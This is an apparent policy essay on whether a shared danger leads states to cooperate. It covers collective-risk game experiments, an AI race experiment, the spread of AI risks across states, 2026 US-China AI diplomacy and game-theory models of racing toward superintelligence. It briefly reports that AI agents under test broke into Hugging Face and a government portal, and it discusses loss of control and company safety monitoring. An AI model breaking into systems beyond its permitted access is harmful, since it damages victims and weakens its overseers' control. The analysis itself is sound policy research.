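In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), 180 students played a game in 30 groups of six. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, or €20 each if split equally, its members kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything they had left with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

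| Risk of losing everything | Expected money if nobody pays | Money if each pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Every player faced the danger in all three versions, and none could buy protection from it. Only the size of the risk differed, and it had a large effect. This is evidence against the strong claim, because players who could not escape the danger still ignored it when the risk was small compared with the price of prevention. Even when the risk was 90 percent and every group had an overwhelming reason to pay, half of the groups failed.

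Players in these games could not talk. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues later ran a version with 240 students and a 50 percent risk, in which some groups could announce what they intended to pay. Without announcements, 5 of 10 groups succeeded when all players started with the same amount of money, and 2 of 10 when some started richer. With announcements, those figures rose to 7 of 10 and 6 of 10.

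In another experiment, in 2013, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West gave some players more money than others and varied who faced the greater risk. Cooperation collapsed when the poorer players were more at risk, because the richer players, being safer, contributed a smaller proportion of their money. This supports the weaker claim that it matters whether the harm reaches those with the means to prevent it.

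Israel Waichman and colleagues (2021) found that unequal harm can also help people cooperate. In their game, groups whose members stood to lose different amounts avoided the disaster more often than groups of equals. Groups whose members differed in wealth, or in both wealth and losses, avoided it about as often as groups of equals. This is evidence against the view that a harm must fall evenly to bring people together. It resembles the earlier finding from treaty models that a player with a lot to lose may do more than its share, provided it can afford to.

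### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked what happens when players know that a disaster would hurt them all but don't know how much they must do to prevent it. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1.00 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost a large sum.

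Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and announced how much they would contribute, though neither was binding. In some groups, a spinning wheel then set the number of chips needed, the size of the loss, or both.

| Chips needed | Loss to each member | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
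| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players still cooperated when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold. Suppose players know that 150 chips are needed, and the other nine have bought 135. The last player can avoid a €15 loss by buying the missing 15 chips for €6, so it makes sense to buy them.

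Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Above 100, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains 20 cents from it: 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that each player gets from every chip. Once the cheap chips have run out, the next one costs a euro. That chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they should all want the group to buy 200, but no player gains by buying one. Their trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, although the harm still falls equally on all ten and its expected size is the same.

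When the students knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least as much as they had promised, but when they did not know it, about four in five contributed less. Most groups that did not know the threshold contributed so few chips that disaster was certain.

Learning where a danger begins may matter more to a government than learning how large it is or that everyone shares it. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that science can locate climate thresholds precisely enough, and recommend changing the incentives instead, as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did. Rules on oil tanker design also changed incentives, because they became more useful to each country as others adopted them.

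Games like these are good tests of whether an incentive can change behaviour, but they are a weak guide to how much it will change the behaviour of a state. The players were mostly students risking small sums for about an hour. They knew the rules and the payoffs, believed the experimenter and spent their own money. No coal industry lobbied them, and they didn't have to persuade a parliament or wait decades for the loss. Negotiators also have advantages over these players, since they can draft binding rules, offer side payments and meet again for years.

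### A race in which only the winner can be harmed

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied competition instead of contributions to a common fund. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward one and a half steps and earned more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

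A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the proportion of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. One can work out from the rules what a player should expect from a nine-round race if each side makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival |
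|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

At 60 or 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe did far worse than two who always chose Safe, and a player whose rival always chose Safe did better by doing the same. But a player who always chose Safe against an Unsafe rival could expect only about 5, so nobody wanted to be the only cautious one.

The researchers had predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. Players often chose Unsafe even at 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices. This appears to count against even the weaker claim, because the players knew that their own choices could lose them everything they had earned.

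They seemed to respond more to their rival. When the two players were level and one had chosen Safe, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe next were more than 80 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind were also more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not prove cause and effect. They also added the 10 percent version later.

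The experiment does not show how players would respond to a harm that falls on everyone. A company that lost the race was not harmed by its rival's recklessness, so falling behind was also a way to avoid the setback. To test the claim about shared danger, the researchers would need a game in which one player's Unsafe choices could ruin both players.

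## Which AI risks do governments treat as falling on everyone?

In the experiment on AI races, a reckless company could ruin only itself, whereas a reckless developer of advanced AI might also ruin its rivals and people in countries that build no AI. But "AI risk" covers several dangers that differ a lot in who would suffer. Some would mostly hurt people abroad, and some might even benefit the state that creates them.

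The table lists answers to three questions about each of six risks. An answer marked "evidence" rests on past events, measurements or officials' statements, sometimes from a related field. An answer marked "judgement" rests on argument, usually because the harm has not happened yet.

| Risk | Would it reach the developer's own state? | Could a rich state shield itself? | Does any state expect to gain? |
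|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, extreme case | Yes (judgement) | No (judgement) | Not from the disaster, but from the development that risks it (evidence) |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes (evidence from COVID-19) | Partly, for a time (evidence from COVID-19) | Probably not (judgement) |
| Large cyberattack | Sometimes (evidence) | Largely, at a price (judgement) | Yes, the attacker (evidence) |
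| Military use | Mainly through accidents or escalation (judgement) | Partly (judgement) | Yes (evidence) |
| Job loss | Yes, perhaps first (judgement, from estimates of exposure) | Yes, by compensating workers (judgement) | Yes, states that are home to AI companies (judgement) |
| Concentration of power | Its citizens more than its government (judgement) | Only by building its own advanced AI (judgement) | Yes, the leading state (evidence) |

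### Dangers with no obvious refuge

Loss of control is the best candidate for an AI harm that would fall on everyone and that no state could escape. If people could neither correct nor stop a system more capable than every human institution, the state that built it would be no safer than any other. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

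Wang is making an argument about a kind of disaster that nobody has observed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities such a disaster would require, though they were improving in some of them. It also said that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a disaster was.

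The answers in the first row also apply only to the extreme case. An escaped system that disrupted banks and power grids for a week would do the most damage where people depended most on those services, and a state with good defences might suffer little. A government can therefore accept that loss of control is possible and still believe it would be harmed less than its rivals.

The evidence is better for pandemics, although it comes from COVID-19, which nobody has shown to involve AI. It killed more than a million people in the United States, the country with the largest biotechnology industry. But some rich countries protected themselves for a while. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had roughly no more deaths than usual over the next two years. At the start of 2022, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with fewer than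 one in ten in low-income countries.

An engineered disease might leave less time to close borders or make vaccines, and AI could give more people access to the knowledge needed to make one. Bengio and his colleagues noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

Of the AI risks, an outbreak that spreads freely most resembles ozone depletion. The harm would reach the countries with the most advanced laboratories, hardly anyone would welcome it, and some of the precautions are cheap, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA. It is hard to see how a state would gain from such an outbreak, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, so at least one government expected some advantage from being able to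 cause one.

### Harms that some states can avoid or exploit

Cyberattacks can also harm the state that launches them. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil producer, causing damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. Russia continued to attack foreign networks afterwards, so the damage to its own economy was evidently not enough to deter it.

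States can do a good deal to protect themselves from cyberattacks. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised cybersecurity concerns, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department had been working with the eleven largest American banks to fix weaknesses and would move on to smaller ones. He was confident of a "smooth transition", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A country with fewer engineers and no access to the best models would have less reason to be confident.

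Armies want AI to harm an enemy, so the harm to their own side would come mainly from accidents or from a war that escalates. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He expects repeated fatal mistakes until a catastrophe forces a rethink, but thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, generals can see the advantage of AI more clearly than the danger, which gives them little reason to hold back for fear of harming their own side.

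Job losses from AI may fall first on the countries that develop and adopt it fastest. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in rich countries and 26 percent in low-income ones, for better or worse. A government can help its own unemployed without a treaty, and its own citizens get the benefit, so international cooperation matters less here than it does for pollution. Cooperation would still help a government that wanted to limit automation but feared that its companies would lose business to foreign competitors.

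The last risk in the table, concentration of power, divides states most sharply. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the "biggest risk" was unequal access to powerful AI, not powerful AI itself. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists the divisions he had in mind: attackers might have better AI than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries might have far more power than all the others. He recommended open models as a remedy, and his business depends on them, but one can agree that unequal access is the biggest risk without accepting that remedy.

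A government that expects to lead in AI has little reason to see this as a harm. In the earlier model, its share of the harm is negative, so a higher estimate of the total harm would make it more eager to continue. Its citizens might disagree if a few companies, or the government itself, used AI to escape public control.

### The attacks of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. AI agents also entered an Australian government portal that year. These incidents gave governments a more concrete risk to consider than a hypothetical superintelligence. But they harmed particular victims, and they did not show that every state would suffer or that the developer would suffer most.

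The attack on Hugging Face offered some evidence that people can defend themselves. Delangue told the Security Council, "We were attacked by AI but, more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." If other organisations can do the same, those with good defensive tools will be able to avoid at least some of the harm from escaped agents.

The incidents are more worrying as evidence about how well developers control their systems. A break-in at one company makes wider damage easier to believe in, as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole did, but the break-in is only weak evidence that the damage would reach every country.

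Governments and international bodies responded mostly with proposals for monitoring and disclosure. A UN-backed scientific panel called for stronger protections after the Hugging Face breach (Legit.ng, *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence*, 2026). Before their September summit, the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Both steps address the kind of failure the incidents exposed, though the public record does not show how much the incidents contributed to either step.

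### What publics and experts fear

Few surveys have covered who people think AI would harm. The 2019 World Risk Poll came close. Its interviewers asked more than 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their own country over the next 20 years. In China, 59 percent expected it to mostly help and 9 percent expected it to mostly harm. Worry was much more common in Europe and the Americas. But the poll is old, and most respondents had never used anything like a modern chatbot.

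More recent surveys show a similar gap. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked about 23,700 people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China, 83 percent said they did, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The difference is large, although Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

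In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Half of respondents in the United States and Italy were more concerned, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. South Koreans are as exposed to a global AI disaster as Italians, so the answers probably reflect more familiar hopes and worries.

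People give starker answers when asked about the most advanced AI. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The wording may have raised that figure, since few people will say they want something before it is safe. Still, the result suggests that many Americans would accept a slower pace.

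In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey of experts, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of the researchers how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent. When the question mentioned AI advances in general instead of an inability to control them, the median was 5 percent. A broader cause should be at least as likely as a narrower one, so the wording must have influenced the answers.

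These researchers estimated the chance of human extinction, which would by definition harm everyone, so they were not judging who would suffer. None of the surveys included a question about whether a disaster short of extinction that began in one country would reach its rivals, which a government would want to know when deciding how to treat those rivals.

### What governments have put in writing

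In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and unintended problems controlling the models. They described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature."

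A risk can be international without falling on every country. British sulphur pollution was international, for example, but it fell largely on other countries. The signatories agreed that AI risks cross borders and called for cooperation, but they did not say that every state would suffer or that the leading developers could not protect themselves. Diplomats can sign such a text while privately expecting their countries to bear very different shares of the harm.

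Chinese officials have since become more specific about loss of control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published by a national standards committee in September 2025, warns that AI could escape human control and that people could use it to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also discusses disruption to employment. The framework is non-binding guidance for developers and regulators, and it appeared weeks after the Chinese government launched a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030.

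American policy under President Donald Trump has put more weight on competition. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, presents AI as a race for global dominance. It also provides for testing advanced models for national security risks, researching how to control them, and screening DNA orders. The administration therefore recognised some of the same dangers as China, but treated them as reasons for the United States to take precautions while trying to win the race.

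A White House framework of March 2026 dealt mainly with domestic harms. It proposed protections for children, local communities and owners of intellectual property, rejected new regulatory bodies and sought to override state AI laws. This account relies on the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), which the database's editors had not yet reviewed. The people the framework sought to protect are American voters or groups with influence over them, which fits the argument that governments act on a harm when it reaches people who matter politically.

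In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to volunteer their most advanced AI models for government vetting for national security risks. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version the previous month because he disliked the text. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, he said the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and he did not want to do anything to hinder that lead.

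### Which topics rivals think they can share

In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. They found considerable overlap in concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how those systems reach their results.

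Two countries may both worry about unreliable software without sharing the harm, because each can fix its own. Such topics are good for starting a conversation because neither side has to concede much. They offer less reason to restrain a rival, since an unreliable system in Shanghai need not hurt anybody in Chicago.

In a related 2025 paper, Ben Bucknall, Siddiqui and others examined which areas of technical safety research rivals could cooperate on without helping each other too much. Joint work can reveal secrets, speed up dangerous capabilities or give one side a chance to sabotage the other. They concluded that shared protocols and ways to verify what the other side is doing were among the more suitable areas. Studying a dangerous capability together would be harder to justify, even if both governments feared it equally, because the research could also help a state use it.

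Scientists have gone further than officials. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, proposed that no AI system should copy itself without human approval, help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Most of these dangers would extend beyond the developer's country. But agreeing was easier for the scientists than it would be for their governments, because the scientists had no military or industrial interests to give up.

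### The Security Council hears about a shared danger

On September 23, 2026, Bengio and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Bengio told its members that they faced a threat "that none of its members would choose, that none can contain alone", and that did not respect borders (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). In terms of the table's three questions, he was in effect claiming that nobody gains, nobody can shield themselves and the harm reaches everyone.

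Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called AI a possible risk to "humanity as a whole" and named misuse and loss of control as the two main dangers. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models. This is a sensible start if states' interests differ least on the risk of pandemics. Sam Altman of OpenAI compared the moment to times when competing countries had worked together on a powerful new technology.

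The governments disagreed more about what to do than about whether AI was dangerous. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and that France wanted an international framework. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband argued that governments could not leave the public's protection to technology companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices.

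The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also promised to watch the technology closely. His position could reflect a belief that AI carries little risk, or that the United States can manage the risk better alone.

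China's support for international rules is also open to interpretation. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI a common asset of humanity and warned against closed blocs, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*. The Chinese government may believe this, but it also has an interest in saying it, because American export rules keep the best chips from Chinese companies. A state that is behind in a race also gives up less by supporting restraint than the leader does.

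British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to turn the general concern about AI into a "pact" on common standards among rich countries at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("A 'coalition of the willing' for AI"), which relays a Politico report, some officials see the plan as a possible victory for middle powers, but few of them know what the pact would contain. It would also need support from the United States and China.

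### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States. In its account of the talks, the Chinese commerce ministry mentioned AI alongside tariffs and new councils on trade and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the talks came while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails and China was courting other countries with open-source AI.

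After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical and differ mainly in that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Neither text specified a danger or who would suffer from it.

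An incident channel is useful even to states that don't believe they share a harm. If an AI agent from one country enters a government network in another, the victim may suspect a deliberate attack. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. Nuclear rivals have used hotlines in a similar way for decades, to reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons.

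On November 10, shortly before the next summit, Bessent described larger ambitions for the dialogue. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he warned against illusions, since American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

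Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a person's involvement. He presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. According to VOA, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

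The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide about life and death"), on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific military limits. It also raises the question of what would count as human involvement, since a commander might approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

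In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, at least as Bessent described it. But both governments had reason to want what it requires anyway, since few leaders would choose to let a machine start a war without them. The understanding is therefore weak evidence that either government has given anything up because of a shared danger.

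Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he told reporters on November 20. His tone had clearly changed since September, when he was reluctant to accept new limits. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

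Trump may have changed his tone because he had become more worried about AI. The announcement came as technology outages in the United States caused him political trouble and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If he connected those outages with AI, the change would fit the weaker form of the claim, in which a government responds to harm at home. But he may also have had political motives, since his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections and he had a summit to present as a success.

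### What they did in the meantime

The two governments changed their actions much less than their language. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China objected. Trump later said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell it none. He also promised to penalise American companies that built data centres outside the United States.

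Chip restrictions could slow AI development in China, but not in the United States. A government that feared loss of control anywhere might still adopt them, reasoning that fewer developers means fewer chances of an accident. But the administration's stated reasons suggest a different motive. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant who attended the business meetings in Shenzhen, as saying farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips.

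At home, the administration relied on promises from companies. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord on AI. On December 3, officials met company representatives, with SpaceX representing xAI, to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set.

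| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that watch whether models access other systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

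These steps address the kind of failure behind the attack on Hugging Face, and auditors may find problems that the companies would have missed or hidden. But they don't limit how capable a model can become or how quickly a company can build it. The companies largely decide what the minimum standards will be, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but that the problem was bigger than any one company.

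Some American politicians want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, responded to Wang's essay by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump still opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He told the Shenzhen summit that AI was almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to watch.

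Bessent has been the most candid about how the administration connects the dangers of AI with competition with China. He told CNBC earlier in 2026 that he did not think the two countries would be holding talks about AI if China were leading. He said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and then roll them out to the world. By his account, the talks depended at least as much on the American lead as on a danger both countries faced.

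In November he described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This makes sense for cyberattacks because better AI can help a state protect itself. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, since a lead does not protect a country from its own systems and may leave it less time to test them. The administration says it shares an interest with China in keeping AI under human control, but in competing with China it treats AI mainly as a danger that a leading state can protect itself from.

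## Would a shared risk of AI catastrophe stop states from racing?

Even if the American and Chinese governments both became convinced that losing control of advanced AI would ruin them along with everyone else, and that neither a lead nor good defences would save them, each might still continue developing it. A government that stopped alone would give up whatever it hoped to gain from AI and still face the danger from its rival's project. Researchers who have modelled such races disagree about whether a shared danger would end them. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much safer a state becomes by holding back while its rival continues.

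### How much danger one state can remove

Conitzer models two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. A player gains 1 from its own process and nothing from the other's. Each process does the same expected damage, r, to both players, and neither can escape it.

He considers two extreme cases. In one, the damage adds up, so if one process does damage r, two do 2r. In the other, a second process adds no danger, perhaps because such systems either always end in disaster or never do.

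| Expected damage, r | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Trust dilemma |

These are one player's results when r is 3/2. The bottom row is the most interesting, because a process now does its own creator more harm than good.

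| This player's choice | The other holds back | The other starts, and damage adds up | The other starts, and a second process adds no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Starts | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

If a second process adds to the damage, each player does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If it adds no danger, a player whose rival has started gives up a gain of 1 by holding back and avoids no harm, so it starts too. Both players know that this outcome is bad for both of them, but neither can improve it alone.

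Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two cases. Suppose a second process adds a fraction m of the damage the first does. A player whose rival has started then saves m·r by holding back, so it holds back only if m·r is greater than 1. That requires r to exceed 2 if m is a half, and 10 if m is a tenth. If m is zero, no amount of damage is enough. Evidence that r is large can persuade both players to want a joint halt, but it persuades a player to stop alone only if that player's own process would add enough to the damage.

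Higher estimates of the risk can weaken the case for stopping alone. Suppose each of two projects independently has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. The combined risk is 75 percent, so a state that stops alone removes 25 percentage points. If each project's chance is 90 percent, the combined risk is 99 percent and stopping alone removes only 9 points. Stopping together would now remove 99 points rather than 75, but a state that cannot stop its rival has less reason to give up its own project.

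Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in the bad outcome of the trust dilemma, since not starting seems the natural default. His best explanation is that developers expect each other to push ahead with a more dangerous system because they always have with less dangerous ones. If he is right, a clear line between ordinary development and self-improvement could help by giving both sides an occasion to change what they expect of each other.

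A description of the danger is not enough to tell which game the players are in. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match 604 AI risks involving several actors with six standard games, and each risk fitted about three of them on average. A language model's sorting is weak evidence about real states, but we would expect this result if the game also depends on the players' gains and alternatives.

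### A 10 percent risk against a 20 percent risk

Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, but they also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival joins it. In the example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that threatens humanity, including the United States. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. The American government considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead because 10 percent is the lower risk.

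Several kinds of evidence could reverse this choice. Inspections might convince the United States that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent. American scientists might find that their own chance of losing control was above 20 percent. The government might also realise that its project could provoke a war. If the chance of a ruinous war before completion were above about 11 percent, the total risk from going ahead would exceed 20 percent.

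The choice also depends on the assumption that foreign domination is as bad as extinction. Suppose the government thought domination was only 40 percent as bad, and gave a Chinese project the same 10 percent chance of disaster as its own. Holding back would then be as bad as a 9.2 percent chance of extinction, slightly better than the 10 percent risk of going ahead. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. A government that shared his view would need much less reassurance about its rival before holding back.

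Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, because racing would endanger even the leading state. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Such an advantage would also require a very sudden leap in ability, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And if the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the state's other institutions.

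They illustrate this with values of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these values, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so fairly weak inspections could give it enough confidence. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be better than even.

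If racing alone were worth 11, however, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no degree of trust would help. A government might well rank the outcomes that way, because it may doubt that its rival would dare to attack, and leaders who expect to control the system may see concentrated power as an advantage. To change their minds, evidence would have to show that the winner itself was likely to be attacked, lose control or be overthrown. Evidence that a disaster would harm everyone supports only part of that case.

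Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They also expect it to be separate enough from civilian AI that inspectors would learn few other secrets. But the leading AI companies also sell AI to the public, so a state that could see a rival's data centre might still not know whether it was being used for a forbidden project or a permitted one.

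### Advancing at the speed of safety

Restraint can mean slowing down without stopping completely. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", or slow down enough for safety research and institutions to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026).

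In the model, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g of less than 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold.

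Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Firms are racing when they develop at speed 1 and pacing when they advance along the safety threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous a race starting from the safety threshold would be. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

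(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that firms get when both race. It is lower because each firm's progress partly cancels the other's gain. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth the danger even to a firm that could count on its rival to pace. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, a firm wants to pace if its rival will reciprocate and to race if its rival will always race.

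With α = 2 and β = 1, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations, the ranges are as follows.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Only racing | Either racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.9 | Hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

These labels describe strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the position of the safety threshold. "Only pacing" means that pacing is an equilibrium but racing from every position is not.

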